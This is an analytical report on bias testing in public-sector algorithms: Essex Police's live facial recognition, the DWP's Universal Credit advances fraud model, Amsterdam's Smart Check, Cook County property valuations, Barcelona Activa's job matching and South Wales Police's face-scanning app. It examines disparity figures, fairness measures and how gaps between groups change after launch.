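The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. By then, according to the force's assessment, the system had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. The number of different people is probably lower, because many would have walked past more than once. The system had produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones, and police had made 120 arrests.

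The Essex Police website gives a figure of just over 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments. This is hard to reconcile with the force's statement in May 2025 that it had already scanned 1.7 million, or with the 39,401 it recorded during one deployment in Southend.

The force has given more than one reason for the pause. In its assessment, it first says it stopped because of three false alerts between 18 and 26 August, but later links the pause to the Cambridge findings. In *Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting*, its May 2026 account of the two studies, it gives only the Cambridge findings as the reason. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit of the force, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

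Essex Police says on its website that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts. The details in its assessment don't fully support this. One of the August images was tiny, but the force described another as reasonable quality. The third was a large side-view picture of a missing child. It falsely matched someone who looked similar with a score of 75, but no false alert in the laboratory had scored above 61. A side view is arguably a poor choice for a watchlist, but a check on image size might not reject it.

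### What changed before the cameras returned

The force raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist photographs. Corsight also adjusted the algorithm and told the force that this had reduced the racial disparity. The force had received both sets of test results before it reported this change to its ethics advisers, so the studies probably did not cover the adjusted version. If so, the evidence for the improvement is Corsight's own claim, and reliance on the supplier's claims was also the problem at launch.

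The February 2026 assessment is still much better than the one critics saw in 2025. It covers two independent tests of the right product, including one on the force's own streets, and reports the ten-point gap. But it says that Cambridge found the system equitable at a threshold of 55, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. Its section on sex discusses make-up and changes in women's appearance without mentioning that the system identified men more often.

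The Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent body that advises public services in Essex, told the force not to ignore either study. It suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed, and planning regular tests of the algorithm. The force says it has adopted the committee's recommendations, though its May 2026 account does not explain the difference in results.

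Deployments resumed in April 2026. By late July the force had scanned another 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and made 57 arrests with no false alerts, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. But the force's own list includes one incorrect intervention on a day with no incorrect alerts, so officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct match.

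In its revised procedure, Essex Police (2026) added quarterly reviews of the people its officers stop after an alert. These could show whether officers treat groups differently once the system flags them, but not whether the system misses more white people than Black people, because a wanted person who walks past unnoticed leaves no record. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. It would have to run another test like the one in Chelmsford to find out whether the gap has closed.

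### Whether unequal detection is unfair

Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation. Suppose that 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past, and the system identifies 55 of the Black people and 45 of the white people. If officers arrest everyone it identifies, they will arrest 22% more Black people than white people. If Black people were also over-represented on the watchlist, the difference would be larger.

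Essex Police replies that the main national concern has been false identification, and that neither study found the system disproportionately misidentified people. The laboratory also gives more weight to false alerts, because they can lead officers to stop someone not on the list. A higher detection rate for Black people does not put innocent Black passers-by at greater risk. A person the police have good reason to arrest has little basis for claiming wrongful arrest because another suspect got away.

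This answers a claim of mistaken identity well, but it doesn't settle whether the police enforce the law equally. In an indirect discrimination case, a court would have to decide whether a greater chance of lawful arrest counts as a disadvantage and, if so, whether the force could justify it. Under the equality duty, the force must consider the gap even if it is lawful, because unequal enforcement could damage relations between racial groups.

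The watchlists also include missing and vulnerable people, who benefit from being found. If the same gaps apply to them, the system is less likely to find a missing white person than a missing Black person, and a missing woman than a missing man. The force cannot dismiss those differences by pointing out that the people it arrests are wanted.

Cambridge suggested a threshold below 55, but the force kept 55 after taking advice from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. He said lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, which was not necessarily worth it. That 0.23% appears to be based on the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. Essex uses a list of about 2,000, for which the increase would be closer to 1 in 39,000 faces, so a lower threshold would be less risky than the advice implies.

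But the laboratory's results at 50 suggest that most of the extra false alerts would involve Black women. Better cameras or watchlist photographs might reduce the detection gap without adding those alerts, since the gap was only about three points when the software found nearly nine in ten people.

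## What fairness checks found in welfare fraud models

Welfare fraud models are harder to check than the cameras in Chelmsford, because officials examine only some claims and nobody knows whether the rest are fraudulent. Even so, two public bodies measured how their models treated different groups. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found large differences and kept its model. The city of Amsterdam corrected its first model, found new differences in a live pilot and abandoned the project.

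### How a model picks out claims

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. Since May 2022 DWP has used a machine learning model to look for fraud in these requests. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how it works:

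1. The department trains the model on past claims.
2. The model gives each new request a score for the likelihood of fraud or error.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the department pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker.
4. The caseworker, who does not know whether the model made the referral, reviews the evidence and approves or rejects the request.
5. The department feeds the result back into the model.

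Age is the only protected characteristic among the model's inputs, because it can affect the size of the advance.

### Why past investigations mislead a model

A model can learn only from claims that somebody has checked, and investigators rarely choose those at random. They follow tip-offs, rules of thumb and the scores of earlier models. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on those claims learns where investigators found fraud, which may not be where most fraud occurs.

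Retraining the model on its own results can preserve the error. If an office starts by checking one group more often than another that is equally honest, it will find more fraud in that group, and the next model may select that group for more checks again.

The labels can also be wrong. DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance, so an honest claimant who cannot produce the right document may be labelled a fraudster. Officials do not always distinguish suspected fraud from proven fraud either. DWP's data protection impact assessment for the model cites around 100,000 advances that the department suspected were fraudulent. A letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), calls them "fraudulent advances claims".

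The usual remedy for selective labels is to check some claims at random. DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk, which helps it find fraud the model missed. It has not published those results by group. Comparing small groups would also require a large sample, because only about 20 of 1,000 random checks would involve a group that makes up 2% of claimants.

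### The analysis released in 2024

The public learned of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) model from the National Audit Office in July 2022. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, says the department had refused many freedom of information requests about such systems. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* says a later audit report found some evidence of bias towards older claimants, and that the department was checking fairness every week.

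In early 2024 the department carried out a fuller fairness analysis. It wrote in its annual report that the results did not present "any immediate concerns of discrimination", but withheld the results, saying fraudsters might benefit. Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that this prevented meaningful scrutiny.

The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed "statistically significant" disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

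That finding and the department's reassurance could both be true. With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, and a gap may favour the group in question. People needed to know the size and direction of each disparity to judge whether the department was right to be unconcerned.

MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department briefed MPs privately on the 2024 results in June 2025. The next month it published a new analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025.

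### What the department left out

According to the department, the 2025 analysis covers only one of the nine protected characteristics, age. Claimants give their date of birth when they apply, but they can skip questions about ethnicity and other equality matters. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have answered the question about it, and too few of the claimants the model referred had done so.

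The department's concern is reasonable, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. But the rule leaves discrimination by race, sex and disability untested while response rates stay low. The department could interview a random sample of the people it refers, or publish the incomplete figures with a range that allows for the missing answers. The Court of Appeal refused to let South Wales Police rely on a similar gap in the evidence.

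To understand the model better, the department also compared UK with non-UK nationals, couples with single claimants, and people who had reported an illness with those who had not. It warned that none of these groupings could be used as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The warning is reasonable for illness, which is broader than disability, and for couples, who may not be married.

The department wrote that nationality "is not a protected characteristic", but section 9 of the Equality Act defines race as including nationality. The Act also allows a racial group to be made up of several smaller ones, so the comparison of UK and non-UK nationals was a partial test for race. The gap between these two groups was one of the largest found.

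### What the figures show

The department published relative likelihoods, which divide one group's rate by that of a comparison group, so a figure of 2 means the first group's rate was twice as high. It called a difference "notable" if the figure was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

These figures do not directly show how often the model wrongly refers honest people. If *a* is a group's relative likelihood of referral, *b* its relative likelihood of a correct referral, and *q* the share of the comparison group's referrals that are correct, then:

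relative likelihood of a wrong referral = *a* × (1 − *b* × *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

The department has not published *q*, so the last two columns below give the result for two possible values.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral | Wrong referral if *q* is 10% | Wrong referral if *q* is 40% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
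| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

People aged 55 to 65 were the worst affected. The model referred their requests almost three times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers were much less likely to find the older group's referrals correct.

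The model referred people aged 66 or over at 49 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44, but the oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data. Since the model could not refer more than 100% of that group, it must have referred no more than about 2% of people aged 35 to 44. The limit for people aged 55 to 65 is about 5.7%.

People who had reported an illness were much less likely than others to be referred. If the same was true of disabled people in the 2024 analysis, the disparity favoured them. Public Law Project nevertheless said the model had discriminated against disabled people, among others.

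### When the department considers a gap acceptable

The department considers it a "good" sign when group disparities in referrals are consistent with disparities in how often caseworkers confirm them. If the model refers a group more often and caseworkers also confirm more of those referrals, the department takes this as evidence that the group's higher referral rate reflects more fraud.

The results for couples show a weakness in that test. The model referred couples slightly less often than single people, but its referrals of couples were far less likely to be correct. The department called these results consistent because both ratios of couples to single people were below 1. But if 40% of referrals of single people were correct, fewer than 10% of referrals of couples would have been, and couples would have been about 25% more likely to be wrongly referred.

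Selective labels also make the nationality figures hard to interpret. Caseworkers rejected about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model may have found more fraud among non-UK nationals because there was more of it, or it may equally have missed more fraud among UK nationals. The department would need the results of its random checks by nationality to tell which. It accepted that the nationality and age figures warranted further action, and promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis.

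### Why the department kept the model

In the same assessment, the department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" and that it was reasonable and proportionate to carry on. Its main argument was that a person makes every decision. It added that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random sampling, and that legitimate requests the model referred took a median of only one day longer than those paid automatically.

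Human review can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the claimant still has to find and send extra evidence. The National Audit Office pointed out that this burden falls more on groups that the model refers for review too often. A day's delay also matters more to someone who has asked for an advance because they can't pay a bill. The median doesn't show the longest delays, and it covers only people whose requests the department approved.

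The model's savings look modest too. Schofield told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the saving at £1.6 million a year at most. The department could not tell the National Audit Office what the model had cost.

The department also credits the model with helping to cut advances fraud by more than half. According to Schofield, the department estimated this fraud at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap so much that the fall is uncertain, and the model's direct savings could explain only a small part of it.

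To decide whether the model was proportionate, a court would have to weigh a small saving against a burden that is also fairly small for most people. The department would have a stronger case if it could show that it had tried a version with smaller gaps between groups and that this version caught less fraud.

### What has happened since

In December 2025, the department published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withheld the model's architecture, the description of its training data and how often it uses the model. Big Brother Watch had already obtained internal documents. The group says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the department had also found disparities in several pilot tools.

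The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), published in July, does not discuss the model's fairness. It covers the overall level of fraud and error, which led the auditor to qualify the department's accounts for the 38th year running. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending on the benefit, mostly because of less fraud over earnings.

In August 2026 the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. The department had assured the IMA that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026), and the IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage. But a model can treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input, and the department had measured such a difference a year earlier.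 Its figures grouped all non-UK nationals together, so the gap for EU citizens could be larger or smaller than the one it measured.

In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and asked for the results by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included no figures by group. The advances model fits that wording because it sends requests to caseworkers, who decide what to do.

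IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is also testing AI to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department had already written an equality analysis of the review programme in October 2024, when it used simpler rules to choose claims. It acknowledged that the rules might discriminate indirectly, because people with certain protected characteristics were over-represented, but considered this justified because targeting found errors in about 12 percentage points more claims.

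Later results make that justification look weaker. Reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they examined in 2024–25, below the 24% the department had expected. In a separate random sample for the department's national statistics, 24% of claims had errors. The department says the two rates are hard to compare because the random sample includes errors as small as 10p. Even so, it should check whether the 12-point advantage still exists before using it to justify a new model.

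### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam set out to build a welfare fraud model, called Smart Check, that was fair from the start. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the result. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published its findings in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave the journalists several versions of the model after a public records request.

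Smart Check scored new welfare applications using 15 variables, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnicity. An investigator would look into any application that scored above 0.56 and could ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications that it should reject.

The training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

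Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
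| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

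This measure is easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city would only need to investigate the people the model flagged and count the applicants in each group. But it makes the gap look smaller. By the false positive rate, applicants who had done nothing wrong were 70% more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch.

By contrast, the share of flags that were wrong was higher for Dutch applicants. Investigators had judged a larger proportion of non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating, so an imperfect model could not equalise every fairness measure across the two groups. Part of the difference in those proportions may have come from the investigators' own judgements.

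### How the city corrected it

The city tried to remove the gap by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators had labelled 40 out of 100 Western applicants and 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. Both groups would look equally risky if the developers used these weights:

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
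|---|---:|---:|
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

The model is then less likely to use variables that happen to distinguish the groups. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

The correction worked on the earlier applications, where Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the city had not tried to correct any other gap, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also widened.

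Better data could reduce a model's mistakes on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says reducing bias on one measure will "always" increase it on another. Reweighting mostly changed which applicants the model got wrong, because it added no new information about them.

### The live pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months in 2023, and this time the flags led to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register gives April to July.

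Gaps in wrongful flagging reappeared, but they mostly disadvantaged different groups than before. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It led to more investigations, although it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

The threshold for flagging applicants was probably too low. More than half the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, so the model was likely to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags. The cause of the reversal between groups is less clear. The applicants may have changed since 2021–22, and some of the difference could be due to chance because the pilot was short.

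The pilot's results may also partly reflect how investigators judged different people. Before Smart Check, caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, and the pilot showed gaps in the same directions. This could be a coincidence. The city could not compare the two methods directly, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' initial check during the pilot.

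In late November 2023, Amsterdam announced that it would shelve the pilot.

### Why the testing worked

Amsterdam is the strongest example here of a public body catching its own mistake. The city had results for real applicants, broken down by group, and kept measuring after its correction appeared to work. If it had stopped after testing the model on earlier applications, it would have recorded the model as fair.

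The pilot also limited the harm, because it lasted only a few months and Amsterdam treated the results as a reason to reconsider. But stopping was easier because the model performed poorly. It is unclear whether the city would have given up a biased model that saved a lot of money. DWP faced something closer to that choice and kept using its model while retraining it.

The pilot put some people through needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city went ahead with the project even though a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised it when consulted.

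Outsiders could check the findings without seeing anyone's personal data. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But they still got far more access than the Dutch government gave the court in the SyRI case, where it refused to disclose the risk model.

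### Rotterdam and the childcare benefits scandal

Rotterdam also scored welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED spent more than a year obtaining the code, training data and model. They found that the model appeared to discriminate by sex and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*.

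That page says Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021, but *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says the city discontinued it in 2023, after the investigation. The paper argues that examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have revealed the bias before launch. This is convincing for a variable such as language skill. But a list of variables does not show how large the gap between groups will be, and Amsterdam's model had gaps even though its developers had left out the obvious characteristics.

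In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes, which drove families into debt. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to select applications for checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Parents, lawyers, journalists and MPs fought for years to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In July 2020 the data protection regulator found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The fraud model was only one cause, alongside harsh repayment rules and officials who suspected whole groups of parents. But nationality was an explicit input to the model, so the tax authority could have spotted this problem by reading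 the list of variables.

| System | Who found the problem | How long it took | Data they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, first model | The city | Before it affected any applicant | Re-investigated applications from 2021–22 |
| Smart Check, corrected model | The city | Within months of the pilot's start | Results of live applications by group |
| Universal Credit advances | The department, under pressure from auditors, MPs and campaigners | Less than two years to the 2024 analysis | Referrals and caseworkers' decisions, without usable data on ethnicity |
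| Rotterdam's model | Journalists | About six years after it came into use | Code, training data and the model itself |
| Childcare benefits model | Parents, lawyers, journalists and MPs, then a regulator | About seven years to the regulator's finding | Families' cases, then the tax authority's internal records |

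## How discrimination arises or changes after launch

Amsterdam's corrected fraud model produced new gaps between groups within months of its launch. Other systems can also change after launch, because the population shifts, staff develop habits, officials choose where to use the systems and suppliers update them.

Assessors can foresee a problem by working out how a gap between groups might arise. To measure the gap, they also need data, much of which does not exist before launch.

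### Prices move while valuations stay fixed

A system can become more or less fair even if nobody changes it. This has been measured in the property tax system of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county estimates what each home is worth and taxes the owner accordingly. It revalues a third of its area each year, so a valuation normally stays in force for three years while house prices keep changing.

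Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied what happened when the county changed how it valued homes. Until 2018, it used simple statistical models and undocumented manual adjustments, and valued cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. It then began using a machine learning model with more detailed location data, in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

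The main measure is the price slope, *b*, in this equation, to which Liu adds controls for place and time:

log(valuation ÷ sale price) = *a* + *b* × log(sale price)

If *b* is zero, the county values cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their price. If it is negative, owners of cheap homes pay too much tax compared with owners of expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, the slope *b* was −0.46 in 2017. At that slope, if one home sells for half as much as another, the county has valued it at about a 38% higher share of its price.

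The slope then moved to −0.38, which cut the 38% to about 30%, although the county was still using its 2017 valuations unchanged. Prices in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter.

Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. If the cheap home's price rises by 50% and the expensive one's by 25% while the valuations stay the same, both homes are valued at 80% of their market price and the unfairness is gone. If the expensive home's price had risen faster than the cheap one's, the unfairness would have grown.

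Liu's results for the new model differ sharply between the three areas:

| Area | Price slope before | Effect of the new model on the slope | Average valuation error |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.22 | Fell from 40.0% to 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | About half as steep as Chicago's | No meaningful change | Fell from 17.1% to 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.46 in 2017, −0.38 before the 2020 revaluation | −0.01 | Stayed at about 26.7% |

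Someone who tested the model only in Chicago in 2021 would have concluded that it made the tax much fairer. The model lowered the valuation of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to a $543,000 one. If the whole change went to the cheaper home, its tax would fall by about $660 a year. The same test in the northern or southern suburbs would have shown no gain. Valuations in the north were already fairly accurate, and in the south the market had corrected part of the problem before the model was introduced.

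The new model's errors also depended on the market. The model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. In the southern suburbs, prices in the fastest-rising neighbourhoods stalled in 2023, so the model overvalued those neighbourhoods. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, so it undervalued them.

The shift from −0.46 to −0.38 happened under valuations made with the old method, so it is evidence more about fixed valuations in general than about machine learning. The size of Chicago's improvement is also somewhat uncertain. Under Liu's preferred test, the probability of an effect that large arising by chance was 3% in one version of the analysis and 8% in another.

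Price is not a protected characteristic either, so Liu separately compared equally priced homes in neighbourhoods with different shares of minority residents. The link between valuations and racial composition weakened in Chicago after the change, but that estimate is less precise.

Before launch, the county could have foreseen that prices would rise at different rates in different places, but it could not have measured the effect, which depended on future prices. After launch, it could track how far valuations drifted from the market by comparing each sale price with the property's valuation. Liu recommends timing fairness audits by movements in the market, since audits on fixed dates can miss them.

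### Staff accept some suggestions and override others

Staff can create a gap between groups by checking a system's recommendations unequally, even when the system recommends each group at the same rate. They can widen the gap by adding people the system rejected. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 20% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. Staff accept 50% of the recommended men but 40% of the recommended women. They also add 5% of the men the tool rejected and 2% of the women it rejected.

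If *s* is the share of a group that the tool recommends, *f* the share of those recommendations that staff accept, and *o* the share of the others whom staff add, then:

share selected = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *o*

This gives men a 14% chance of selection and women a 9.6% chance, about a third lower, even though a test of the tool alone would show no difference between them. Staff can also correct a biased tool. To tell which is happening, an employer has to record the tool's recommendations and the staff's decisions for each group.

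Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, did not have those records. It matches job seekers with employers using a commercial search platform called TalentClue. An analyst reads the employer's vacancy, chooses search terms and filters, looks through the profiles the platform returns and sends a shortlist to the employer.

An audit by Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal:

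| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women therefore did about as well as men for the lowest-paid and part-time jobs but worse for the rest. Even within the same sector, the vacancies matched to women usually paid less. The gap was also wide at ages 46 to 55, with 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reaching a shortlist.

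The audit cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the analysts. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform ranks people, and the agency kept no record of search terms or of why analysts rejected a candidate. Differences in the candidates' skills or experience, which the data did not include, may also explain part of the gap.

The best clue to the analysts' influence is how shortlisted candidates differ from those matched to a vacancy. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of matched candidates, their share was 4.9 percentage points higher on the shortlist. Analysts drew up the shortlists, so their choices probably caused some of the change. Data on experience is missing, so it is unclear whether those choices were unfair.

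The figures for some of the smaller groups are less reliable. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of entries for non-binary candidates and 11.9% of those for men, but there were only 285 non-binary entries, so about ten were shortlisted, and some of those may have belonged to the same person. A quarter of the records did not include the candidate's gender.

The data included nobody over 55, although this age group made up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or somebody may have removed their records when preparing the data.

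The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed, falling from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have reduced the gap to around 3.3 points, so the lower overall rate explains much but not all of the fall. The agency had no record of retraining the platform or trying to reduce the gap. An auditor would have reported a serious problem in 2017 and a much smaller one in 2022, but would not have known why it had shrunk.

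Barcelona Activa could have foreseen some of this by reading the platform's list of search filters, which included sex and age. Measuring it before launch would have been harder. The agency could have asked several analysts to fill the same sample vacancies using test profiles that differed only by sex, and compared their shortlists. But analysts may behave differently in a trial than under the pressure of daily work.

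### Officers choose whose face to scan

Even perfectly accurate software can be part of a discriminatory practice if officials use it on some groups more than others. In 2025, South Wales Police, the force that lost the *Bridges* case, used a phone app for operator-initiated facial recognition on 257 adults and 14 children, two of whom were under ten.

Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those South Wales Police officers chose for face scans, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says Big Brother Watch obtained the figures under freedom of information law.

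Even if the software made mistakes equally often for everyone, ethnic minority residents would still face more false matches per head, and more of the consequences of correct ones, because officers scan them more often. Arrests followed 48% of matches in 2025, and a third led to no further action.

How large the disparity looks depends on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Ethnic minority share | Expected number among 271 people | Relative likelihood of a scan |
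|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Population | 7% | 19 | 4.2 |
| People arrested | 11% | 30 | 2.6 |

The actual number was about 65. The last column shows the rate for ethnic minority people divided by the rate for white people. For the population, this is (24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93). Chance does not plausibly explain either result, because the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 19% to 29%.

The population figure is useful for describing how the burden falls on residents, but less so for assessing officers' decisions, because residents differ in how often they meet the police and some of the people scanned may live elsewhere.

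Arrest figures better reflect the people officers deal with, but an arrest also depends on an officer's judgement. If the police arrest too many ethnic minority people, comparing scans with arrests hides part of the bias. Arrests are also a poor comparison for scans unrelated to crime. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the app about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died.

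A better comparison would be with everyone the officers could have scanned under their own rules. According to South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2024), an officer needs a ground for a scan, such as suspicion of an offence or a risk of serious harm. The person must also be unable or unwilling to give their details, or the officer must reasonably suspect that the details are false. The force would need to know the ethnicity of everyone who met these conditions, including those whom officers identified another way.

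Officers may scan someone because of a language barrier, though they are supposed to try an interpreter first. This could raise the ethnic minority share of scans even if officers are no more suspicious of ethnic minority people than of others. The force might still have to justify that disadvantage, and better access to interpreters might reduce it.

Even the better comparison would miss some bias. If officers are quicker to disbelieve ethnic minority people who give their names, more of those people will meet the conditions for a scan. The force could compare how often scans of each group produce a match, since a lower rate for one group might mean officers scan its members on weaker evidence. But a group the police have arrested more often will have more photographs in the database, and so may match more often.

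Arrests are probably the most useful comparison available for scans of suspects, if the force separates those scans from the rest. A ratio of 2.6 is large enough to need an explanation, but it does not prove that officers discriminated.

#### What the forces had foreseen

The two forces had considered the possibility before launch. Their data protection impact assessment, completed in November 2024, included the risk that the public might "perceive" that officers were using the app disproportionately on ethnic minority people. They rated the risk as high, but as low once officers had to record the perceived ethnicity of everyone they scanned. Keeping records makes a disparity visible, but someone has to act on the figures to reduce it.

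South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR) Legal Mandate* (2024) explains how the forces intended to comply with the equality duty. They relied on a National Physical Laboratory test that had found no identifiable bias in the software. They also discussed how officers would use it, covering lighting, picture quality and checks on possible matches. They said their staff knew how to apply the duty from activities such as stop and search, but they did not examine whom officers might choose to scan.

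Racial disparities in an older scheme for handheld biometric checks had been a warning. The Justice Gap reported that Black people were four times as likely as white people to be stopped and scanned, and Asian people twice as likely. Only eight of the police forces that responded to researchers provided information on ethnicity.

When the Welsh forces launched the app in December 2024, Big Brother Watch said that trial data already showed South Wales Police disproportionately targeting ethnic minorities. That evidence may have been weak, because officers scanned only 35 people in the three-month trial described in Biometric Update's *South Wales Police claim success with facial recognition app trial*. A group of that size that matched the population would have included two or three people from ethnic minorities.

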